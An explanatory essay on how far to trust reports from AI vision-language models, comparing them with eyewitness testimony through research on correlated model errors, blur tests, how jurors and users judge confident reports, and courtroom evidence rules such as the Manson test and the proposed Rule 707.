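Repeated runs of one model can all make the same mistake, so a majority vote helps only a little. Suppose a model almost always mistakes a shadow for a dent in 8 of 100 photographs, and misjudges each of the other 92 in 2% of runs. A single run gets about 10 photographs wrong. A majority vote over many runs gets 8 wrong, and the runs agree almost perfectly on those 8.

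Comparing reports from different models is a limited check, because the models tend to fail on the same questions, even when they come from different families. Models in a family, such as Qwen2.5-VL, share training data and design. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) compared the answers of 17 open vision-language models from eight families on three sets of questions about images. On the main set, of about 20,000 questions, the correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they succeed and fail on the same questions.

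For two models with the same error rate p and correlation r,

chance that the second errs when the first does = p + r(1 − p)

If two models each err 10% of the time, a correlation of 0.53 means that when one errs, the other also errs 58% of the time. A correlation of 0.67 raises this to 70%. The 60% in the example above is therefore realistic for models from different families, if the correlation stays the same at that error rate. The conversion is rough because most of Bugaud's models erred more than 10% of the time and the scoring gave partial credit. Some of the overlap may also come from unclear pictures or faulty answer keys, which would lower every model's score on the same questions.

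Bugaud estimates that the 17 models were equivalent to between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters, depending on the set of questions. A vote that gave more weight to the more accurate models was right 86.7% of the time on the main set, compared with 86.3% for the best single model. On another set, the vote did slightly worse than the best model. Five of the 17 models belonged to the Qwen2.5-VL family, and their shared mistakes could outvote a model that was right. It is therefore reasonable to treat answers from three versions of Qwen as closer to one opinion than to three.

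Models' errors on text questions are also correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on one leaderboard, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The 60% in the example is instead how often the second observer errs at all when the first does. If both figures applied to two models that are each wrong 10% of the time, they would pick the same wrong option in 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 3.6% of cases.

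The study also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models won't necessarily be more independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%.

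The overlap between models' mistakes varies. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports low correlations between the errors of models with different designs on college-level questions with images. An insurer that wants to use two models should therefore measure the overlap on its own checked photographs, by counting how many of one model's mistakes the other also makes. The test needs to be large, because if the first model makes only 10 mistakes and the second repeats 6, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%.

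### A person and a model

People learn to see very differently from models, so their mistakes might overlap less with models' mistakes. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef tested this in *Can You Trust What You See?* (June 2026), using the kind of photograph people submit in insurance claims and consumer disputes, such as damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. They collected 200 real photographs and had six image generators each produce an imitation of every one. Four models judged all 1,400 images, and 136 people without forensic training judged 20 each.

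| Observer | Real photographs judged real (%) | Synthetic images detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 64 | 65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 54 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 32 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100 | 32 |

The four models come from three companies, but the correlations between pairs of them ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. All four missed the same 38.8% of the synthetic images. Tan and colleagues calculate that four independent models would have missed about 9.9% in common.

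Much of that gap arises because some generators' images are hard for every model to detect. Even if the models had erred independently on each generator's images, the paper's detection rates for each generator imply that about 29% of the fakes would have got past all four. The reason for these shared misses makes little difference to an insurer, who won't know which generator a fraudster used. Treating an image as synthetic whenever any of the four models labelled it synthetic would have caught 61% of the fakes, only about three points more than Gemini 3 Flash alone.

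The correlation between people's judgments and any one model's was only 0.26 to 0.34. People often judged whether a scene made sense, while the models mostly described textures and lighting. All four models confidently accepted as real a synthetic picture of burnt toast served with fresh tomatoes. One person rejected it, reasoning that nobody would serve burnt food with good tomatoes. But random human mistakes probably explain part of the low correlation, since each image received fewer than three human judgments on average.

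On 18.8% of the images, most people were right and most models were wrong, and on 10.4% it was the other way round. Both groups were wrong on 15.2%. Combining their answers could therefore help, but these figures don't show how to tell which group is right when they disagree.

The models never labeled a real photograph synthetic, so an insurer could accept that label from any of them and have a person judge the remaining images. People detected about half of the images from the hardest generators. If they also detected half of the fakes that all four models missed, the combination would detect about 81% of the fakes. However, people also called 36% of the real photographs synthetic, and this rule would not reduce that error rate.

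Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims contain a synthetic photograph. The rule would flag about 40 of those and about 340 honest claims, so only about one in ten flagged claims would be false. That may be good enough for deciding which customers to ask for a second photograph, but not for refusing to pay.

The rule also depends on the models tested. Claude Fable 5, released later, labelled 23% of real photographs artificial in the August 2026 portrait study, so an insurer couldn't rely on its "synthetic" label alone. Nobody appears to have repeated Tan and colleagues' comparison using newer models. Whichever model is used, the person should record a judgment before seeing the model's answer. Otherwise, the two judgments may become as hard to separate as the statements of witnesses who have talked to each other.

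### Going back to the recording

A recording can expose a mistake that every observer shares. After the murder of the Swedish foreign minister Anna Lindh in 2003, the police kept witnesses together in a small room, where they talked to one another. One mentioned that the killer wore a camouflage military jacket, and several others then described the same jacket to officers. Police included the jacket in a national alert. Gabbert and colleagues recount that surveillance footage showed the killer in a grey hooded sweatshirt.

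An AI report about a file always starts with a recording, which human witnesses rarely have. In December 2025, a program that drafts police reports from body-camera footage wrote one for the police in Heber City, Utah, in which an officer turned into a frog. According to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026), the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing at the scene, and the program mistook the film's dialogue for part of the incident. In FOX 13's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, a sergeant said this was when "we learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports".

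There is some doubt about where this happened. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, includes a local story in which a man repeats what his son-in-law, who works for the West Jordan police, told him. In that version, the frog appeared in a West Jordan report and the film was *Harry Potter*. The Heber City account is better supported because it comes from a sergeant speaking about his own department.

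In either version, the error resembles a witness's confusion about where a detail came from. The microphone picked up real words, but the program attributed them to the wrong source. A second program working from the same soundtrack could easily make the same mistake, so its agreement would have been weak evidence that the first program was right.

The frog error was easy to notice because it was absurd. If a crime drama had been playing, the report might have included a threat or a gun, and an officer reading it might not have noticed anything wrong. Even an officer who was at the scene can't always tell from reading a report whether it is accurate. Fortune (2024) describes a sergeant in Oklahoma City whose AI-drafted report included another officer's mention of the colour of a suspect's car, which the sergeant didn't remember hearing. He took this as a sign of how good the report was. But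 if the detail had come from a television, he wouldn't have remembered hearing it from an officer either, so only the recording could show where it came from.

Checking a whole recording can take as long as writing the report by hand. A user can save time by asking the model for a timestamp, or a place in the image, for each important claim, and then looking there. This won't reveal what the model left out, so it's worth checking a few other parts as well. These checks only show whether the report matches the file, and the file may have missed what happened behind the camera.

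### Changing the part of the image that matters

Sometimes the user looks at the photograph and still can't tell whether the report is right, as with a door in a dim car park. The user can then edit the relevant part of a copy, which takes minutes, and see whether the report changes. Nobody can test a witness to a robbery this way, because the robbery can't be replayed with the robber in a different coat.

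Removing the image altogether shows whether a report depends on the picture at all. Changing one part is a stricter test. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each image that the question was about and measured how far this moved the probabilities of the next word in the model's answer:

sensitivity = sum over all words of p × log(p ÷ q)

Here p is a word's probability with the original image and q is its probability with the blurred one. Zhang called an answer insensitive if the sum was below 0.05. An answer can meet this definition even if its probability changes somewhat. For example, with natural logarithms and only two possible answers, the sum stays below 0.05 when blurring the image lowers the probability of "yes" from 90% to about 79%.

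Across six small and medium-sized open models and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of answers were insensitive. For Qwen3-VL-8B, about 42% were insensitive in a sample of 200 when the blur covered only the relevant part of the image, and 6% when it covered all of it. A test that blurred the whole image would therefore have missed most of these cases.

Information about the blur had usually reached the models. Zhang took 83 cases in which Qwen3-VL-8B had been insensitive to the blur and trained a simple classifier on the output of each model's visual encoder. The classifiers could tell blurred images from clear ones 72% to 79% of the time, yet the models' most probable answer changed in only 2% to 11% of the cases. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the low rate of change is partly a result of how Zhang chose the cases. Zhang didn't use the other five models' answers to choose them, yet those answers hardly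 changed either, which is more evidence that different models are insensitive to the same things.

An answer that survives the blur can still be right. If a model correctly says that there is no dog in a picture, blurring part of the picture shouldn't change its answer. On questions about whether an object was present, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 10.5% of the answers least sensitive to the blur and none of the most sensitive ones. On another benchmark the pattern was reversed, with error rates of 15% for the least sensitive answers and 25% for the most sensitive. But Zhang shows six pictures on which three models all gave the wrong answer with a probability above 99%, and the blur hardly affected their answers. Neither a second model nor a confidence score would have caught those mistakes, whereas the blur at least showed that the answers didn't depend on the relevant part of the picture.

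Expectations learned from text can produce answers like these. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, give the example of a picture in which women play soccer on a beach while men play volleyball. A model has to complete the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach." "Volleyball" is the likely answer from the words alone, and the model may still give that answer after receiving the picture.

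The researchers looked at cases in which four small open models had kept a wrong answer suggested by the text. The models usually recognised what was in the picture, correctly answering questions like "Is soccer being played in the image?" in 64% to 93% of these cases. But they rejected false combinations, such as women playing volleyball, in only 16% to 30%. In cases where the models did use the picture to correct their first guess, they rejected such combinations 53% to 61% of the time.

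Fang and colleagues compared answers with and without the image, but altering the image would expose the same problem. If someone blurs the women's game and the model still completes the caption with "volleyball", the answer probably didn't come from the women's game. Fang and colleagues note that this bias is harder to find in stronger models when the conflict is simple. Neither they nor Zhang tested the leading proprietary models of 2026.

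The insurer can run the test without access to a model's probabilities, by counting answers in fresh sessions. An employee makes one copy of the photograph with the rear door blurred and another with an equally large patch of the front bumper blurred. The second copy shows whether the model reacts to any blur at all. With 100 sessions for each version, two models might give these results:

| Version of the photograph | Model A answers "dented" | Model B answers "dented" |
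|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 90 |
| Front bumper blurred | 88 | 89 |
| Rear door blurred | 86 | 12 |

The models agree completely on the original photograph. But Model A reports a dent almost as often when the door is too blurred to judge, so its report is almost no evidence about the door. It may be responding to the question, or to the look of an old car. Model B's report depends on the door, but it could still be wrong, because the model may have mistaken a shadow for a dent and the blur would hide either one.

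The employee can separate those two explanations by testing Model B on the insurer's checked photographs of undamaged doors in similar light. This is safer than asking an image generator to paint in a smooth door, because the generator might add marks of its own. The employee should also label every altered copy clearly, so nobody mistakes it for the customer's photograph.

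## How people judge confident reports, and what improves their judgment

After these checks, the insurer's employee still has to pass the model's report to a manager, who decides whether to pay the claim. The manager may never see the photograph and, like a juror, has to judge from the report how likely it is to be right. Psychologists have tested how well people judge reports from witnesses, and a few researchers have tested how well people judge reports from AI models.

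### How far confidence sways jurors

Slane and Dodson (2022), in *Eyewitness confidence and mock juror decisions of guilt*, combined 35 studies of mock jurors, who are volunteers judging a simulated case. Confident witnesses were modestly more persuasive than hesitant ones, by 0.21 to 0.36 standard deviations depending on the measure. If we pick at random one juror who heard a confident witness and one who heard a hesitant witness, the first will be more convinced about 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% if confidence made no difference.

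Jurors have good reason to give some weight to a witness's confidence at a properly run lineup, but they mistakenly gave just as much weight to confidence stated at trial. By then, other people may have reinforced the witness's choice. *Judging Eyewitness Evidence* (*Judicature*, 2020) adds that a courtroom identification hardly tests memory, because the witness can see who is sitting at the defence table. In Uriah Courtney's case, the victim said she was 60% sure at the lineup but was certain in court. Someone who treats the two statements alike has no reason to prefer the first.

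### Believing the wrong witness

Many mock-juror experiments use scripted witnesses, so they can't show whether the jurors believed the right people. Helm and Chen (2025), in *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, used real identifications. Their witnesses watched a two-minute video of someone stealing a laptop, tried about five minutes later to pick the thief from six photographs, and answered questions on camera about their choice. Then 487 American adults each judged four of these recordings, without being told that two showed correct identifications and two showed mistaken ones.

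The adults accepted 78% of the correct identifications and 37% of the mistaken ones. They were therefore about 2.1 times as likely to believe a correct identification as a mistaken one (0.78 ÷ 0.37). With a likelihood ratio that low, a person's belief is rather weak evidence that the witness was right. Only 26% of the adults judged all four recordings correctly, though guessing would have produced 6%.

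Helm and Chen describe this as a tendency to believe too much. On average, people accepted about 58% of the identifications when half were correct. That excess is fairly small, and they might reasonably have expected more than half to be correct. They often couldn't tell which ones to reject, which is a greater problem. When an identification was mistaken, people who recognized the mistake were no more confident in their judgment than people who believed the identification. In a jury room, a mistaken juror could therefore easily persuade a less confident juror who was right.

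The researchers also compared the written reasons of people who judged at least three recordings correctly with those of everyone else. The better judges more often cited what witnesses had said about how good their view was, how hard the choice was and how well they remember strangers' faces. The others wrote more about how detailed and consistent a witness's description was, and about signs of hesitation. This analysis was exploratory and doesn't show that relying on detail caused the mistakes.

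### Judging by demeanour

Jurors and judges often say they watch a witness's eyes and hands. In *Non-verbal cues in eyewitness testimonies do not predict accuracy or credibility assessments*, Raver, Lindholm and Alm (2025) looked for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as fidgeting and looking away, in 680 statements by 36 honest witnesses to a filmed assault. None of the behaviours reliably distinguished correct statements from wrong ones. Witnesses showed an average of 2.4 of them per correct statement and 2.5 per wrong one. With so few witnesses, the study could have missed a small difference, but a juror watching a single witness would have little chance of using a difference that small.

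The behaviours didn't predict how credible viewers found the witnesses either. But viewers rated people who testified in a second language as less credible than native speakers, although both groups were equally accurate. Less fluent speech may partly explain this, and the researchers suggest that prejudice may too.

People do little better at detecting lies. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview* cites a meta-analysis of 24,483 judges, who correctly classified 47% of lies and 61% of truths. They therefore called 39% of truths lies, so a judgment of "lying" has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 (0.47 ÷ 0.39).

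Removing the speaker's face doesn't seem to help people detect lies. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, gave 246 people true and false stories as video, sound or written transcripts, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the formats. Many participants also had mistaken beliefs about the signs of lying. About 60% thought that liars correct themselves more often than truthful people, but earlier research had found that they do so less often. Liars also tend to give fewer details, so detail helps somewhat in detecting lies, but it may not expose honest mistakes, because a witness who remembers the wrong man may still describe him in full.

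### Warnings and instructions

Courts usually try to help jurors judge witnesses through instructions from the judge. A useful instruction would reduce jurors' belief in unreliable witnesses more than their belief in reliable ones. If it reduces both equally, it has only made jurors more cautious, like the stricter instruction that made a model report fewer fire extinguishers.

In 2012 New Jersey introduced a long jury instruction that explains how memory works and how police can influence a witness. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, tested it on 335 mock jurors, who watched a filmed murder trial. In the weak version of the case, the officer asked leading questions, knew who the suspect was and approved the witness's choice. In the strong version, the officer did none of this. The paper also describes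 an experiment by Pawlenko and colleagues, in which 293 students read about a different murder trial. Some saw a 24-slide lesson on judging eyewitnesses. The table gives the percentage of jurors who voted guilty in each experiment.

| Experiment | Help given to jurors | Weak identification | Strong identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papailiou and colleagues | Ordinary instruction | 23 | 26 |
| Papailiou and colleagues | New Jersey instruction | 9 | 12 |
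| Pawlenko and colleagues | Ordinary instructions | about 30 | about 30 |
| Pawlenko and colleagues | Slide lesson | 16 | 55 |

The New Jersey instruction cut guilty votes by 14 points in both versions of the case. Each group had only about 80 people, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement in their ability to tell the versions apart. However, *Henderson Instructions*, named after the court case behind the instruction, also found general scepticism in a study of 468 adults. The slide lesson did help people distinguish strong identifications from weak ones, but Papailiou and colleagues doubt that courts would readily adopt it, partly because it's unclear who would present it.

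Brief warnings have done little to improve how people judge witnesses. Helm and Chen warned some of their participants that a convinced witness may be wrong. They told others that witnesses are wrong about 35% of the time when their confidence is low, 25% when it is moderate and 5% when it is high. Neither instruction reliably improved people's judgments. In *Effects of Jury Warnings on Perceptions of Eyewitness Credibility and Defendant Guilt*, Pennekamp and Rubínová (2025) compared a general warning with two more specific ones about confidence and found no effect on how jurors saw the witness or the defendant. Jurors also failed to distinguish low from medium confidence when witnesses expressed it in words. Since everyone received some warning, the experiment is evidence that the specific warnings added nothing, but weaker evidence that warnings in general are useless.

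Short instructions about what to do with a particular piece of evidence have worked better. Garrett, Crozier and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitizing jurors to eyewitness confidence using "reason-based" judicial instructions*, had a judge briefly explain why jurors should discount confidence in the courtroom and consider confidence at the lineup instead. In the first study, of 1,614 people, this reduced guilty votes, but that could again have been general scepticism. The second study, of 2,911 people, varied the witness's initial confidence. Jurors distinguished stronger witnesses from weaker ones best when the judge gave reasons and also told them directly what to consider. Lockamyeir, Carlson and colleagues (2023), in *Keep it simple*, concluded that concise instructions may help jurors give less weight to courtroom confidence.

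These instructions may work because they give jurors one statement to use and another to ignore. A general warning leaves them to decide which witnesses to doubt and how much. But jurors can follow these instructions only if someone recorded the witness's confidence at the lineup.

### What people think a language model knows

People also have trouble judging whether a language model's answer is right. In two experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them how likely the answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers compared people's estimates with the models' internal confidence, the probability a model assigns to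 its answer, which users don't normally see.

People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. With GPT-3.5, their estimates differed from its actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% or 60% of the time, and chance is 50%. Steyvers calls these differences between people and models the calibration gap and the discrimination gap (UC Irvine, 2025).

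The choice of questions may explain some of the overestimation. The researchers deliberately included many that the models answered with low confidence, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were right only about half the time. Someone who expected the models' usual accuracy would have guessed too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people had so much trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

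Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at judging them. The researchers had the models write each explanation at three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Across the three models, people ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the briefest, a difference too small to show that long explanations harm people's judgment.

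The explanations also came in unsure, somewhat sure and sure versions, and people gave higher estimates when the wording was surer. The researchers then selected the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This result is a simulation, because nobody in the experiment used a system that adjusted its wording to match its confidence.

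Better judgments of the model didn't lead to better answers on the academic questions, because most participants knew too little to improve on a doubtful answer. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, but they would have been right 39% of the time if they had kept its answer. A warning that a report is doubtful is therefore most useful to someone who can check the report, for example by inspecting the car.

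### Readers who cannot check the picture

Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, studied people in a position closer to the claims manager's. Fifteen blind and low-vision people tried to identify unreliable claims in descriptions of nine difficult images, including blurred photographs and crowded charts. For some images they received one description, and for others a list of nine, with three each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For the rest, they received a combined description and a summary of where the nine descriptions agreed and disagreed.

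Each column in the table covers 45 attempts. It leaves out opinions and a few irrelevant comments.

| Claims that participants called unreliable | One description | List of nine | Summary of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Impossible to verify from the image | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Sound, but doubted by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |

The summary increased justified doubts from 18 to 91 and mistaken ones from 5 to 13. Participants became more suspicious, and their average rating of the descriptions' reliability fell from 5.8 out of 7 to 3.9. They also became better at identifying bad claims, as mistaken doubts fell from 22% of the total to 13%. The improvement is probably smaller than the counts suggest, because nine descriptions contain more mistakes to find than one does.

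When participants had a single description, they doubted claims most often for lack of detail, then for tentative wording. One participant trusted a description of a chart because "it sounded more factual", although it was among the descriptions with the most errors. When participants had several descriptions, they almost always looked for disagreements instead, which sometimes misled them. One person doubted a correct statement about Romania on a map because it appeared in only some of the models' descriptions.

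Eleven of the 15 liked the summary best. Most found the list too long to remember while a screen reader read it aloud. No one seems to have repeated this study, or the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, with models from late 2026. Newer models may make fewer or different mistakes, but their users still have to judge reports they can't check.

### What carries over from jurors to users

People give too much weight to detail and fluency, whether the report comes from a witness or a model. Helm and Chen cite research in which mock jurors found less detailed testimony less believable, and in their own study the participants who judged less accurately often mentioned detail. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations increased confidence, and Chen and colleagues' participants treated missing detail as a warning sign. This habit belongs to the person judging the report, so it can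 carry over from witnesses to models even though the two make mistakes for different reasons. It may mislead people more with models, which can easily produce large amounts of fluent detail, even describing a car's number plate when they were given no picture.

A model's manner is even less informative than a witness's, because the company that makes the model can set the tone of every report it writes. Steyvers and colleagues made models sound sure or unsure by instructing them to, whatever their internal confidence. The researchers also suggest that training on people's preferences may favour long, persuasive explanations. If so, readers' liking for detail could influence how models write as well as how people judge the result.

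Developers can also use this control to help readers, by matching how confident a model's wording sounds to the model's measured accuracy. A court can't adjust a witness's testimony in this way.

Unlike jurors, who normally hear a witness once, users may receive hundreds of reports from the same model and learn what it gets wrong. Two of Chen and colleagues' more experienced participants distrusted numbers in descriptions. Another remembered that an app had been very bad at numbers but seemed to have improved, so what users learn about a model can quickly go out of date.

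Users can learn how accurate a model is only if they find out which of its reports were wrong. An insurer that inspects a car whenever the model reports a dent will discover the false reports but none of the dents that the model missed. If it inspects only when a customer complains, it will mostly hear about mistakes that cost customers money. Inspecting 50 randomly chosen cars each month, whatever the model reported, would give employees a less biased estimate of the model's accuracy.

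### Rewriting a report for the claims manager

Suppose the employee would normally forward this report on the car in the dim car park:

> The photograph clearly shows a silver hatchback in a dimly lit car park. Its rear door has a pronounced dent about 20 centimetres wide, with creased metal and a scuff along the lower edge, consistent with a slow collision with a bollard. This assessment is highly reliable.

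The manager learns a lot about the supposed dent from this, but nothing about how often such reports are right. A better version might read:

- **Finding:** The silver car's rear door is dented.
- **First answer:** The model gave this answer to a neutral question, with a confidence of 92 out of 100. It later gave 98, after an employee had agreed with it. Use the 92 and ignore the 98, because the employee's opinion may have raised it.
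- **Tested record:** In photographs taken in similar light, this model reported a dent with a confidence of 90 or more for 70 of 100 dented cars and 2 of 100 undamaged ones. About one in ten of our cases involves a real dent, so about 8 in 10 of these reports should be right.
- **Disagreement:** Three models each described the photograph three times. Seven descriptions mention a dent and two call the mark a shadow. Estimates of its width range from 5 to 20 centimetres, and only one description mentions a bollard.
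- **Next step:** Have someone inspect the door before deciding the claim.

At the rates found in the insurer's earlier trial, if one case in ten involves a real dent, 1,000 cases would produce 70 correct confident reports and 18 false ones, so about 8 in 10 confident reports would be right. That figure doesn't account for the disagreement here, because the trial didn't measure how often a report is right when two of nine descriptions contradict it. The manager also shouldn't count the seven matching descriptions as seven independent witnesses, since the models may be making the same mistake.

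The new version moves the width and the bollard out of the finding, where they would make the dent seem more certain than it is. It also gives a reason for ignoring the later confidence figure, as the judge did in Garrett and colleagues' study.

Nobody appears to have tested a report that combines all these features, so the insurer should try it on readers first. It could collect reports that inspections have since shown to be right or wrong, give different versions to different employees, and count how many reports they accept. The results might be:

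| Version | Right reports accepted (%) | Wrong reports accepted (%) | Likelihood ratio of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 70 | 1.3 |
| Original with "AI can make mistakes" | 45 | 35 | 1.3 |
| Rewritten | 85 | 25 | 3.4 |

In this example, the general warning halves the number of both wrong and right reports that employees accept, so an insurer that counted only the wrong ones would think the warning had worked.

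## What courts require before a machine's report counts as evidence

The insurer can choose how much proof it wants before acting on a model's report. In a trial, the judge first decides whether the jury may hear the report, and if it is admitted, the jurors decide how far to believe it. American courts have a long-standing test for eyewitness identifications, but the federal rules of evidence contain no test written for AI reports.

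### The test for eyewitnesses

In May 1970 Jimmy Glover, an undercover trooper in Hartford, Connecticut, bought heroin from a man who stood in a doorway for two or three minutes. Glover described the seller to a colleague, who left a single photograph in Glover's office. Two days later Glover identified the man in it, Nowell Brathwaite, as the seller. Showing a witness only one photograph is very suggestive, as the state conceded. In *Manson v. Brathwaite* (1977), the US Supreme Court still allowed the identification as evidence because the Court considered it reliable.

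Under the *Manson* test, the defendant first has to show that the police used an unnecessarily suggestive procedure. The judge then weighs the harm that the suggestion could have done against five signs of reliability:

- how good a view the witness had
- how closely the witness paid attention
- how accurately the witness had already described the culprit
- how certain the witness was at the identification
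- how much time had passed since the crime

Researchers object that suggestion can inflate what witnesses report about their view, attention and certainty. In a 1998 experiment, Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield showed people security footage of a gunman, then asked them to find him among photographs that didn't include him. Everyone picked an innocent person. Those who were then told that they had picked the suspect remembered having had a better view, paying closer attention and feeling more certain than people who were told nothing. A judge who relies on such a witness's answers may therefore excuse a suggestive procedure because of distortions the procedure caused. The witness's earlier description and the time between the crime and the identification are safer to rely on if the police recorded the description and the dates.

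The test also doesn't cover many mistakes, because in *Perry v. New Hampshire* (2012) the Supreme Court limited it to suggestive circumstances that the police had arranged. Some states go further. Since 2011, defendants in New Jersey who produce some evidence of suggestion have been able to get a hearing that examines both system and estimator variables.

A court that applied the *Manson* test to models could make the same mistake. If an officer asks a model to confirm that a man in a video is the suspect, the question may make the model both more likely to say "yes" and more confident in that answer. The court shouldn't then treat that confidence as a reason to overlook how the question was asked. But anyone with access to the model can ask it a neutral question in a fresh session, which wasn't possible with Glover.

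### When a machine is the source

In 2003, American officers arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado near the Mexican border and accused him of re-entering the United States illegally. He said he was still in Mexico when they arrested him. An officer entered GPS coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a labelled marker north of the border. Lizarraga-Tirado objected that the marker was hearsay, an out-of-court statement used to prove that its content is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay, with many exceptions, because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made the statement.

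The appeals court agreed that a marker placed by a person would have been classic hearsay, but it allowed this one because a machine had placed it. The court considered it enough to apply the authentication rules, which require a party to show that an item is what the party says it is.

Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Machine Testimony* that some machine outputs depend on the credibility of their source, much as testimony does. Examples include camera images, clock readings, breath test results and the output of software that interprets DNA. The machine's credibility is not at issue when an email program passes on someone's message, because the claim comes from the sender. Nor is it at issue when a machine serves only as a tool, or when a party uses its output for some purpose other than proving that it is true. When a model describes a video, the jury depends on the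 credibility of both the camera and the model.

Roth's "black box dangers" correspond loosely to the dangers of human testimony. A machine's programming can lead it to produce falsehoods, whether people wrote the program or the machine learned it from data. The machine can also give imprecise or ambiguous output, or analyse an event wrongly. Mistakes by the people who build the machine, supply its data or operate it can cause any of these problems. Roth wrote in 2017 that memory loss doesn't affect machines, but this is less true of an AI agent that reports from its own incomplete notes.

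Roth doesn't think that putting the machine's operator on the witness stand necessarily solves the problem. A person who merely repeats an output may create what Roth calls a "veneer of scrutiny". The article proposes other ways to give jurors the information they need:

- **Access before trial:** The other side could run the machine with different inputs, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to an expert.
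- **Prior outputs:** It could see what the machine had reported earlier, just as criminal defendants can get certain earlier statements by prosecution witnesses.
- **Design and testing:** Lawmakers could require tests before anyone uses a machine, and disclosure of its source code where necessary.
- **Scrutiny at trial:** Courts could allow evidence that undermines the machine's credibility, test it in the courtroom, instruct jurors about it or require other evidence that supports its output.

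Being able to run a vision-language model is probably more useful than having its source code. The code is little help in predicting how the model will interpret a face, because that depends mostly on billions of numbers learned in training. Running the model on other faces tests this directly.

### Testing the process

Edward Cheng and Alexander Nunn drew the line differently in *Beyond the Witness* (2019). According to Roth's reply, *Beyond Cross-Examination* (2019), they separate evidence based on a person's judgment from evidence produced by a standardised process. They think cross-examination suits the first kind. For the second, they would give the other side more information before trial, error rates from tests with known answers, and a right to examine the process directly. They therefore see little point in requiring a laboratory analyst to testify about a routine test that the analyst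 won't remember.

Roth agrees that cross-examination is a poor way to test a process, but argues that most evidence mixes process and judgment. A dog that signals traces of petrol after a fire may be responding to its training, its own sense of smell or unconscious cues from its handler. A DNA report depends on both machines and an analyst's decision to depart from the standard settings. Even an eyewitness's choice from a set of photographs depends partly on how the police arranged them.

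So Roth would offer the same tools for human evidence wherever they help. A defendant identified from photographs may learn more from a recording of the procedure than from cross-examining a sincere witness. Error rates could also help jurors assess a forensic examiner who relies on personal judgment. But error rates can't be used to check every output. Testing DNA software on known samples can show how often it wrongly links someone to a sample, but can't easily show whether its estimate of ten trillion to one should have been one trillion to one.

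Roth's objection is especially relevant to AI models that anyone can question in ordinary language. A laboratory can run a standard test the same way every time, but one officer may ask a model an open question while another may name the suspect. Cheng and Nunn's methods could still test the model's report if the test included the officer's wording, the choice of image and any earlier conversation.

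### Proposed Rule 707

In the United States, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires a party that calls an expert to show that the testimony is probably reliable, and the rule also covers any AI output that the expert relies on. But the rule doesn't clearly apply when no expert testifies, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to these rules. An officer who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program, without knowing how it works, might be able to report the result without meeting the rule's reliability test.

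In August 2025 the committee published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. It applied to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offered without an expert, if the same evidence from a human witness would have fallen under Rule 702. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft to refer to "artificial intelligence" instead. Under the revised version, the party offering the evidence has to show that it:

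1. will help the jury or judge decide the facts
2. rests on sufficient facts or data
3. comes from reliable principles and methods
4. applies those methods reliably to the case

The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system produced it reliably. In exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate. The party would also have to give the other side fair notice. The rule would exempt facts that courts already accept as beyond reasonable dispute, and the committee discussed distances from Google Maps as an example.

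The explanatory note advises judges to ask whether anyone has tested the system in circumstances similar enough to the case, whether independent evaluators and the other side have access to it, what records it keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce its output. If nobody can explain how a system reached a result, the note advises judges to exclude the evidence in most cases, though an expert could overcome this by describing the training and presenting good test results. That exception matters for vision-language models because researchers can measure their error rates much more easily than they can explain a particular answer.

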